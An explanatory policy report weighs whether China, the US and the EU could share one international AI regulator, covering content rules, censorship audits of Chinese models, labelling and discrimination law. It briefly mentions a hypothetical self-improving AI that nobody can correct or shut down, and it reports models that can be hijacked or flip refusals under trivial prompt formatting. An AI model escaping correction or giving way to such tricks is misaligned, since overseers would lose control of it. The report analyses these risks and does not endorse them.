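# Can China's and the West's AI safety priorities be reconciled in one international regulator?

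## What would a single international AI regulator do, and who would have to agree?

An international AI regulator would be a standing body of states that sets binding rules for AI and can check or enforce compliance. No such body exists as of December 2026. Governments have so far created bodies with more limited tasks, including a United Nations scientific panel on AI and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China initiated and which opened in Shanghai in July 2026. The idea of a stronger body predates them. In July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that AI needed a global watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency, as Gabbott recounts in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*.

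A single regulator would be difficult to agree on because the governments that would have to join want different things from it. China, the United States and the European Union all say that AI must be safe, but Chinese rules prioritize control of political content and social stability, European rules individual rights, and US policy national security and technological lead. All three now also cite catastrophic risks.

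### What the body would do

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives an early list of the jobs an international body could do, split into two groups. The first covers research and its spread: safety research, agreement on the facts, joint development of AI, and access for countries that lack it. The second, "rulemaking and enforcement", covers setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. The table below divides much the same jobs into six functions.

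| Function | Familiar example | Does it make the body a regulator? |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | No |
| Sharing benefits | Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries | No |
| Setting standards | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Only if the standards bind |
| Certifying | European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which approves aircraft designs | Yes, if nobody may operate without the certificate |
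| Inspecting | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Yes, if there are binding rules to inspect against |
| Sanctioning | UN Security Council, which can order embargoes | Yes, if the sanctions enforce binding rules |

A regulator therefore needs binding rules and some power to check or enforce them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) provides neither. More than 30 governments and organisations nominated experts to advise on it, including China, the EU and the United Kingdom but not the United States. The report summarises the evidence and makes no policy recommendations, so it can bring governments closer to agreement on the facts but cannot oblige a company to do anything.

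Ho and colleagues also matched each function to the problem it could solve. They judged that common standards can harmonise national rules and make development safer, but do nothing by themselves about rivalry between states. Only monitoring compliance and controlling inputs clearly help with that. In 2023 they found several organisations working on consensus and standards, some export controls on chips, and very little oversight or certification. Monitoring, the function most needed between China and the United States, therefore has the least to build on. They expected it to be very difficult across major geopolitical divides, though they allowed that the major powers might share an interest in the safety of advanced systems.

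### What it would regulate

Ho and colleagues had in mind highly capable, general-purpose AI systems, now usually called *frontier models*, meaning those at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Fable 5, from the US company Anthropic, was one in mid-2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the US Commerce Department used export-control law at that time to bar foreign nationals from accessing it.

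A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of very large-scale harm. The standard example is a novice who makes a biological weapon with an AI model's help. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help such a novice.

An *existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of human control over the future. One example is an AI system that keeps improving itself until nobody can correct it or shut it down. Scientists disagree about how likely this is, and some people in AI policy regard the subject as a distraction from present harms such as biased sentencing software. Some Chinese scientists share the worry. In 2021 Wen Gao, who directs a major Chinese AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper arguing that runaway self-improvement would end in catastrophe unless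 people prepared countermeasures. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, treats that paper as an early sign of concern among scientists with access to the Chinese leadership.

### Who would have to agree

In China the state and the Communist Party overlap so heavily that analysts call the country a party-state. Its main AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), writes and enforces most of the binding rules. The CAC doubles as the office of a party commission under Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, as Sheehan explains in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*. The CAC's director is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department.

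TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee under the CAC, turns broad rules into specific tests. It now has a working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai AI Lab. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise one another's test results, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The proposal is modest, but it came from a working-group chair in the committee that would have to carry it out.

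China's foreign ministry would probably do the negotiating, since its arms control department coordinates the ministry's work on AI. But the Asia Society points out that the ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the Cyberspace Administration of China or the security services. An agreement signed by the ministry would therefore not by itself change what Chinese regulators do.

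"The West" is at least three parties. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) notes that the United States had no binding federal AI law as of early 2026. Most of its civilian expertise in testing frontier models sits in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which tests models by agreement with the companies and cannot license or block them. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, mainly to look for dangerous cyber abilities. This too is voluntary, but some in Washington already fear that it will grow into a licensing system. The Asia Society finds that in both Washington and Beijing, the people with authority over models are mostly not the people who know how to test them.

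The European Union, by contrast, has a binding law, the AI Act, whose duties take effect in stages. Providers of AI systems in sensitive fields such as hiring and policing must show that the systems meet the Act's requirements before putting them on the market. Developers of general-purpose models take on extra duties once training passes a *compute threshold* of 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

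The United Kingdom belongs to neither camp. It hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and runs an AI Security Institute. Other allies have their own rules and interests. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and Japan, like the Netherlands, restricts exports of chipmaking equipment to China.

Of these parties, the United States and China matter most, because they build most of the technology. There is no official count of frontier models, and the closest substitute is a hand-picked list of "notable" models. From that list, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 50 of the 95 models of 2025 to the United States, 30 to China, 5 to South Korea and 2 to Europe. The gap in computing power is wider. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself,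 according to an October 2026 figure in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Yet in March 2026 the best US model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*, though both countries have released newer models since. If either country stayed out, the regulator's rules would not cover one of the two main sources of the risk.

Europe's influence comes more from its laws and export controls than from its computing power. Epoch AI found that Germany and France played only marginal roles in the world's AI computing clusters as of May 2025. But any company that wants European customers has to follow European law, which gives the EU a say over products built elsewhere. The Netherlands also helps decide who can make advanced chips through its export controls.

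### One word for safety and security

Chinese has a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". In English-language debate, "AI safety" usually refers to preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control. In Chinese documents, *anquan* can mean that, but it can also mean protection against hackers or control of politically sensitive content, and readers can often tell which only from context.

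TC260's own English version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* uses "safety" in the title but "security" in the first principle, which commits to "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security". A second version, from September 2025, covers catastrophic risks in more depth, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

The ambiguity has already caused one dispute over what a text meant. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on *anquan* that included testing their models. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw the pledge as a sign of surprising consensus with Western developers on safeguards. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) responded by pointing to a Chinese testing standard that 10 of the 17 companies had helped to draft. Under the standard, developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it monthly.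 It lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity.

That is strong evidence of how Chinese companies test chatbots today, but it does not settle what *anquan* means in every context. In July 2024 the party leadership called for oversight of AI *anquan* in a passage that also covers disaster relief, drug safety and biosecurity, and addressed AI-generated content in a different section. Sheehan concludes that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public in that passage, but concedes that it was unclear which ones.

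The broad meaning of "AI safety" would make a treaty easier to sign but harder to apply consistently. China, the United States and the EU all signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 on frontier risks, which placed no new requirements on anyone. They could as easily agree that "every frontier model must pass an AI safety assessment before release". A Chinese official could then test a model's answers about Taiwan while an American official tested its answers about pathogens, and both would be following the treaty.

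### When two priorities count as reconcilable

A single regulator can reconcile two priorities if the parties want the same rule or can accept different rules within the same body. In either case, someone must be able to check that the parties comply. A shared statement about *anquan* ("safety" or "security") is not enough, because it does not specify what an inspector would look for.

Two governments can want the same rule even if they rank risks differently. In a hypothetical case, Norland's government fears unrest most, then engineered germs, then biased hiring software, and Sudland's government ranks them in the reverse order. Both could still accept a rule that no company may release a model before testing whether it helps people make germ weapons. Each would rather the rule bind both countries than neither, and that preference is enough for them to agree. Gabbott makes the same point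 about ethical traditions, arguing that people can often agree on a specific statement even when they reach it from different starting points.

Now suppose that Norland also forbids chatbots from mocking its president, while Sudland's constitution protects mockery. No common rule is possible on this point, but both countries can still belong to one body if its charter lets each set its own rule at home. That arrangement fails if Norland insists that Sudland's companies obey the ban when they serve customers in Sudland.

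Simple arithmetic shows why compliance needs checking. Suppose germ testing costs a country 2 units, spares it 1 unit of expected harm and, because germs cross borders, spares its neighbour 5. If both countries test, each ends up 4 ahead (1 + 5 − 2). If neither does, each gets 0. But if one secretly skips the tests while the other continues, the cheat gets 5 and the honest country gets −1. Both countries gain from the rule, but either can gain more by cheating, so the rule will last only if someone can detect it.

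The inspector becomes unnecessary if testing spares the country that does it 3 units of harm instead of 1, because that country then benefits from testing (3 − 2 = 1) whatever its neighbour does. The proposal in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) in effect relies on this case. Sheehan thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now, and proposes "AI safety in parallel": each country reduces the risks for the sake of its own security, and the two exchange testing methods and warnings. He grants that this may not be enough. A regulator would be useful for risks where self-interest alone leads to too little testing, but nobody yet knows how much of the danger from AI comes from such risks.

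Even with inspectors, the checking may be poor. Levy and Perl distinguish two steps that regulators tend to treat as one: a political authority decides how much risk is acceptable, and engineers then measure whether a system stays under that limit. They say the EU, China and the United States have all failed to set a numerical limit. On measurement, they cite experiments in which trivial changes to the formatting of a request made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20% of the time, so whether a model passes an inspection could depend on how the test requests are formatted.

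Counting chips looks easier than measuring behaviour, since Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But an inspector working from declared imports would have missed the chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI estimates that these amounted to the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

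## Could one set of rules cover what AI systems may say?

*Content rules* are legal limits on what an AI system may say or show. China's are far more detailed than those of the United States or the European Union, and even set how many test questions a chatbot may get wrong. Many of China's rules restrict criticism of the state that Western law protects, so one rulebook could not cover everything. But China and the West ban some of the same material, such as sexual images of children, and China and the EU both have rules on labelling AI-generated content.

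### What China requires of a public chatbot

China's main regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve virtues that includes patriotism and harmony. It also forbids content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability.

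Article 17 requires providers to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC, China's main AI regulator, before launching a service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". A general chatbot fits that description because people can ask it about the news or have it draft a petition. The CAC counted 238 services that completed the filing in 2024, according to Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. The Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a Chinese company that serves only foreign customers.

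The Measures don't specify how a company would show that its chatbot upholds socialist values. TC260, the CAC's standards committee, addressed this in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of the standard by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and an institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the standard. It is recommended, not mandatory, as the "T" in its number indicates, but its introduction ties it to the filing process. CSET's translators doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and release new models so quickly.

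The standard's 31 risks fall into five groups:

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violating core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, unauthorized use of someone's likeness |
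| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance |

Western governments also restrict much of what is on the list, but it mixes restrictions they could accept with ones they could not. For example, it puts promoting terrorism in the same group as harming the national image. No item names biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

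A company must first check its training data. It must sample each source before and after collecting from it, and drop the source if more than 5% of a sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, which means any of the 29 risks in the first four groups. Suppose a company samples 1,000 articles from a foreign newspaper and finds that 60 of them, or 6%, harm China's image. It must then drop the whole newspaper, including the articles that contain none of these risks.

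The company then filters the data it keeps. For this and later checks, it builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight risks under socialist values and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. It has to update the library every week.

Besides the general bank of 2,000 or more test questions, the standard's assessment method calls for 500 that the chatbot must refuse and 500 that it must answer. The must-answer questions have to cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects.

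### Working through the test

Here is how a hypothetical chatbot might do, using the smallest samples that the standard permits:

| Test | Questions | Needed to pass | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean answers, as judged by people | 1,000 | At least 900 (90%) | 930 | Pass |
| Clean answers, as judged by software | 1,000 | At least 900 (90%) | 915 | Pass |
| Refusals of must-refuse questions | 300 | At least 285 (95%) | 291 | Pass |
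| Refusals of must-answer questions | 300 | At most 15 (5%) | 24 | Fail |

The chatbot fails overall because it has to pass every part. More caution would not help, since it already refuses too many questions. The company has to get it to answer at least nine more of the last 300 questions, and those answers must still avoid the 31 risks. The chatbot therefore needs to give an acceptable answer to a question about the political system instead of refusing.

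The 90% rate pools all 31 risks. A chatbot could give 100 bad answers in 1,000 and still pass that part, even if all 100 were political. In practice, the regulator seems stricter about politics. Pan and Xu quote a Carnegie Endowment finding that the CAC's teams concentrated on politically sensitive questions when they audited models. After its three-month campaign against AI abuses in 2025, the CAC reported that companies had become better at blocking political and pornographic content.

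### What audits of Chinese models have found

Researchers outside China have tested the results by putting the same questions to Chinese and Western models. In an audit published in the peer-reviewed journal *PNAS Nexus* in 2026, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, putting each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

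Some answers were worse than refusals because they were false. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for OpenAI's models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who died in Chinese custody, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology.

Pan and Xu repeated the questions in English to test whether poorer training data on these subjects could explain the Chinese models' refusals. All models refused less often in English, but the gap between Chinese and American models remained larger than the gap between languages. The gap between the two groups also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so general caution or weak technology cannot explain all of it.

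*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more precise test, which changed only the country a request concerned. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the country was China than when it was a foreign or fictional one. The researchers then varied whether a request involved organizing people and whether it favored the government. Organizing had the larger effect, and the models refused more often when asked to help mobilize people, even for a peaceful rally in support of the government.

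This fits earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors left up much criticism but removed posts that could lead people to act together. It also makes a compromise on wording less likely. Western negotiators might accept a rule against inciting violence, but not one against helping to organize a peaceful march.

In September 2025 CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing center, reported that three DeepSeek models it tested repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as four American models did. For the newest DeepSeek model, V3.1, the rate was 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Later that year CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.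 CAISI had expanded its question set by then, so these scores aren't comparable with DeepSeek's.

CAISI did this work under a presidential plan that directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the US Commerce Secretary presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". Although independent researchers have found the same pattern, Beijing would be very unlikely to accept CAISI as a neutral examiner of political content.

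American models also refuse some requests for political criticism. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical poems about governments and their leaders, sending the requests in English from Australia. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports that the models refused 34% of requests about five states that punish such criticism, including China, but only 14% of those about five freer places. A model's country of origin did not predict its refusal rate well. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% of the requests about restrictive states, DeepSeek-V3 refused 35%, and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none.

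Training data may be part of the reason. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that commercial models give more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. GPT-4o's Chinese answer was the more favorable one 84% of the time, according to *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026). After the researchers trained an older Meta model on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state, it gave an answer more favorable to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the language comparison on current models and found the effect persisted. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favorable to China in both languages.

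None of these audits proves that Chinese law causes the refusals. Chinese and American models also differ in training data and design, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that comparing models by origin cannot separate the effects of these differences from those of the law. Pan and Xu found that the one Chinese model in their sample from before the Interim Measures refused least, but it also came from a university, which might explain the difference. I expect the law matters a great deal, given how closely the models' behavior follows it, but the audits cannot measure how much it contributes.

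The results also go out of date quickly. China Media Project found that the share of complete answers in Chinese fell from 52% with one DeepSeek model to 30% with its successor about a month later. A further update gave more stock replies that read like party statements, perhaps partly because models need to answer political questions acceptably and not just refuse them. An inspector who counted only refusals could mistake the shift to stock replies for greater openness.

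### What Western law protects

The First Amendment to the US Constitution prevents the government from banning speech because of the opinion it expresses. The exceptions are narrow and include incitement to imminent violence, true threats, defamation, fraud, obscenity and sexual images of real children. A treaty could not widen them, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that international agreements cannot override the Constitution.

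US courts have already applied free-speech protection to AI-generated content. A federal judge struck down a California law against political deepfakes (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2025, *China’s AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*). It is less clear how far the protection extends to a chatbot's own output. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat such output as protected speech.

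European law allows more restrictions. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, content is illegal if it breaks EU law or the law of a member state. Germany, for example, punishes Holocaust denial, which the First Amendment protects. The largest platforms must also reduce "systemic risks" to society. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, who work for a free-speech organization, consider such duties so vague that companies may suppress lawful speech to be safe. Their ranking of six jurisdictions puts the United States first and China last. Even a body with only Western members would struggle to agree on one list of forbidden content.

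The closest thing China and the West have to a shared text on speech is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty. It protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. States may limit that freedom only by law, and only where necessary to protect other people's rights, national security, public order, public health or morals. The United States and all EU members have ratified the covenant. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it, so it is not bound by Article 19.

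China could point out that national security and public order are among the permitted reasons for restricting speech. But the Oversight Board notes that the UN committee that interprets the covenant considers laws that punish criticism of the government incompatible with it. The United States has a reservation rejecting Article 20, which requires states to ban war propaganda and incitement to hatred.

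China's broader answer is *digital sovereignty*, the principle that each state may choose its own path and rules for digital technology. On this view, what a chatbot in Shanghai may say about the party is an internal matter. Western governments reject that as a justification for censorship, but the principle makes it easier to agree that each state should set its own content rules, because a government that claims this right has little ground for imposing its rules on others.

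### Where the rules overlap

| Content | China | European Union | United States | Could there be a common rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | Banned | Banned | Banned, with limits where no real child is involved | Yes |
| Fake sexual images of real people | Banned | Apps that make them banned | Publishing them is a crime | Yes |
| Fraud | Crime | Crime | Crime | Yes, with a narrow definition |
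| Labels on AI content | Visible and hidden labels | Hidden marks, plus disclosure of deepfakes | State laws, such as California's | Yes, for the technical format |
| Hate speech | Banned | Partly banned | Mostly protected | No |
| Criticism of leaders | Restricted | Largely protected | Protected | No |

A common rule would be easiest to agree on for sexual images of children, though its wording would still matter. China bans pornography altogether. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on computer-made images that involved no real child, and Congress responded with narrower laws. A common rule would have to stay within those limits or let the United States apply it more narrowly.

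"Nudification" apps turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. The European Commission announced in December 2026 that the AI Act's ban on them had started to apply. The ban also covers AI-generated sexual images of children. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 instead punishes people who publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. China's Civil Code forbids using technology to forge someone's likeness. The EU, the US and China could probably all accept a rule that no company may offer a tool designed to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

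A rule on fraud would have to cover deception for gain, such as cloning a relative's voice to ask for money. The Chinese standard uses a much broader category, "false and harmful information", which officials could apply to rumors about themselves. A treaty that borrowed that phrase would extend the rule to political speech.

Labelling AI-generated content is the most practical area for cooperation. Since September 2025, Chinese rules have required visible labels on AI-generated content that might mislead people, and hidden labels in the file's metadata. The hidden label includes the provider's name or code and a reference number. Platforms must check for it and tell users when content is, or may be, AI-generated. If a user asks for a version without the visible label, the provider may supply it but must record who received it and keep that record for at least six months.

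The EU's AI Act has similar aims. Providers must mark AI output so that software can recognize it, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The duties are lighter for satire and art. A publisher does not have to label AI-written text on public affairs if an editor has reviewed it and someone takes responsibility for it. The Act does not require a record of who asked for an unlabelled copy.

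An international body could therefore set a common format for the hidden mark, so that European platforms could recognize AI-generated videos from China and Chinese platforms could recognize those from Europe. The mark would only need to show that AI made the content. China could still require the provider's code and user records at home. Western governments would have good reason to refuse to make those part of the international standard, because they would help governments trace anonymous critics.

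### The price of leaving political speech out

Each state would have to set its own rules on political criticism, protest, hate speech and disinformation. China would give up little at home, since the CAC could keep its filing system and continue to block foreign services. But China would lose the chance to use the regulator against foreign companies whose models discuss Taiwan or Tiananmen freely. It would also have to test for political obedience separately from privacy, discrimination and accuracy, because the present standard combines them and other members could not accept a pass as evidence of safety.

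The harm to Western countries is harder to contain because Chinese models are also used outside China. Many are *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download and run the files that determine their behavior. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that developers had built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. Some restrictions are built into the files. *R1dacted*, a study cited in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), traced censorship in DeepSeek-R1 to the model itself, not just to DeepSeek's online service. A school in Nairobi could run a history tutor on such a model without knowing that Beijing's rules had shaped its answers.

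Developers can undo some of this censorship. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, and a model derived from it that acknowledged the camps. But developers have to know about the censorship before they can fix it. The Oversight Board wants companies to notify users when a law or a government request has influenced a refusal. That would help, and it would not require China to change what its chatbots say at home. China would probably still resist, since foreign users would learn from each notice that the Chinese government had censored the answer.

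Western governments would also have to keep their own content disputes out of the body, including those over European rules on disinformation and the White House's demand for "ideological neutrality" in the models it buys. In return, they could test Chinese models for dangerous abilities without first agreeing on what those models may say about the Chinese Communist Party.

For that to work, the charter would have to list the permitted tests by subject, because a general duty to assess *anquan* would also allow tests of political content. Testers can already assess a model without covering political content. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) examined a leading Chinese model's general abilities, its resistance to hijacking, and its safeguards against helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but had no section on political content.

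## Could one set of rules cover discrimination, surveillance and other rights?

China, the European Union and the United States all prohibit discrimination, and Chinese and European AI rules use similar wording. They differ more in how they constrain the state. Some rules bind only companies, while others also bind the police, and only some governments let people take complaints to an independent court or regulator. A single international body could probably set a common test for biased hiring software, but it would have far more trouble supervising police surveillance.

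### What the texts prohibit

Besides setting content rules, China's Interim Measures require providers of generative AI to take effective steps against discrimination when they design algorithms, choose training data, and build and run their services. The text lists eight grounds: ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation and health.

These grounds, plus a catch-all, make up the nine risks in TC260's "discriminatory content" category. Under the 2024 draft translated in CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025), the company checks its training data with keyword searches, classification software and manual spot checks, and records what it finds. For the data used in fine-tuning, a later and narrower stage of training, an assessor then draws at least 4,000 samples at random and compares them with those records.

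Such checks would catch insults about women in the training data. They could easily miss a hiring model that scores women lower than equally qualified men, because no sentence in its data or output needs to mention women.

A separate Chinese regulation on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, covers unfair treatment by algorithms. Online sellers may not use algorithms to charge customers unreasonably different prices because of their preferences or buying habits. Delivery platforms must protect couriers' pay and rest when software assigns their orders. Levy and Perl argue that China classifies AI risks mainly by a system's power to shape political discourse, and much less by harm to individual rights. Their view fits the rules for deciding which services must have a security assessment, but the pricing and delivery rules protect individuals from companies.

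The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others. Since February 2025 it has banned social scoring, predictions of crime based solely on profiling, and, except for medical or safety reasons, emotion recognition at work and in schools. The uses it classes as "high-risk" include hiring, credit scoring, policing and asylum decisions. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, keep records, and design the system so that a person can oversee it.

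The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, delayed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and until 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The EU formally recognised the first of these standards on 14 October 2026, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). It covers companies' quality management, so it does not settle how much bias is acceptable.

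In the United States, the idea that a practice can discriminate through its effects alone goes back to a 1971 Supreme Court case about job tests. American lawyers call this *disparate impact*, and EU law has much the same concept, called *indirect discrimination*. The concept matters for AI because software can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as the law allows. He argued that the doctrine pushes employers to balance their staff by race, and so to treat people according to race. The agency that enforces employment discrimination law then told its staff to close complaints that rested on disparate impact alone. But Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991, so workers can still sue on their own.

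A second order, in July 2025, addressed "woke AI" in government procurement. Agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models must not favour. Its main example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings. The order doesn't restrict what companies sell to anyone else. Still, a developer that adjusts a model to treat groups more evenly for European customers might have to explain the adjustment when selling to an American agency.

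Some states and cities have kept or added the kinds of rules that the federal government is dropping. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on workers or applicants. New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. In December 2025, another presidential order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and criticised Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so American companies still face different rules in different states and cities.

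On the wording alone, then, the EU might find it easier to draft an anti-discrimination clause with China than with the current US administration.

### Who has to obey, and who hears complaints

| Law | Does it bind the police? | Where can a person complain? |
|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | No, only providers of services to the public | The provider or a government regulator |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law | Yes, with exceptions for official duties | Regulators and courts, both under party leadership |
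| EU AI Act | Yes, except for national security | National regulators and independent courts |
| US constitutional and civil rights law | Yes | Independent courts, and federal agencies for some claims |

China's privacy law applies to state bodies and gives people a right to an explanation when an automated decision seriously affects them. But officials don't have to tell people that they are collecting data if telling them would impede the officials' duties. When a state body breaks the law, its superior or a government regulator orders it to correct the problem.

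*A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, by Mathias Risse of Harvard University, describes a Chinese system that strictly regulates how companies handle citizens' data but leaves that data open to the state, with no meaningful independent oversight of official access. Risse uses Hong Kong as a test case. It had independent courts and a free press when Britain handed it over in 1997. Beijing imposed a national security law in 2020, and a court later used that law to sentence the newspaper owner Jimmy Lai to 20 years in prison. If those protections gave way in Hong Kong, a promise of independent review on the mainland would be hard to rely on.

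### A biased hiring system

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply for jobs through the same software, which passes 300 of the men and 180 of the women. The women's pass rate is 60% of the men's. US federal guidelines from 1978 treat anything below 80% as a warning sign.

A woman rejected for a job could go to court in all three places. In the United States, a federal judge in California ruled in May 2025 that older applicants could pursue a joint age-discrimination case against Workday, whose software screens job applications. In the EU, she could rely on existing equality law, and from December 2027 the software's provider will also have to show that it examined its data for bias.

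In China, the Interim Measures probably wouldn't help her, because they don't cover tools that a company uses only internally. But a 2007 employment law lets victims of job discrimination sue. In 2019 a court in Hangzhou awarded 10,000 yuan to a woman whom a resort had rejected because she came from Henan province. The resort had recorded that reason on her application. A woman whom software has ranked lower would have much less evidence.

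An international body could help with that problem by requiring companies to calculate pass rates for each group before selling hiring software. The calculation is the same in Shanghai and Chicago, and no government would have to open its security services to inspection. If the body also set a legal limit, such as 80%, the United States would be the most likely to object. Countries would be more likely to accept a rule that only required companies to publish the figures.

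### Police face recognition aimed at an ethnic group

The AI Act allows police to use live face recognition in public only for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. They must be looking for a specific individual, and a court or independent authority normally has to approve the use first. Street cameras that alert police whenever software classifies a passer-by as a member of a particular ethnic minority would fail those conditions.

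The EU's protection still has gaps. The Act bans software that infers race from faces, but makes an exception for sorting biometric data in law enforcement. It doesn't apply to national security. Risse also criticises the uses it allows in migration control and asylum cases.

The United States has no federal law specifically on police face recognition. But its Constitution makes it very hard for the government to justify singling people out by race, and victims can sue. The retreat from disparate impact would not affect a lawsuit over police using face recognition to target a racial group, because the targeting would be deliberate.

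China's constitution also forbids ethnic discrimination, but Chinese courts cannot strike down government actions for violating it. In Xinjiang, a region with about 12 million Muslims, the authorities have combined face-recognition cameras, DNA and voice databases, and compulsory phone software. Risse describes how a central platform used such data to produce risk scores that led to detention. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims there may amount to crimes against humanity. The Chinese government rejects that finding and calls its policy counter-terrorism.

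A common ban on ethnic targeting would achieve little if each government could decide for itself what counts as counter-terrorism. The regulator would need access to police databases, and China seems very unlikely to grant that in Xinjiang. The United States and many EU members would also be reluctant to open theirs.

### Social scoring, and what China's system is

Risse describes China's social credit system as a mixture of local experiments, compliance records for companies, and national blacklists for specific violations. Western accounts have often described it as a single AI-generated score for every citizen, but no such score exists.

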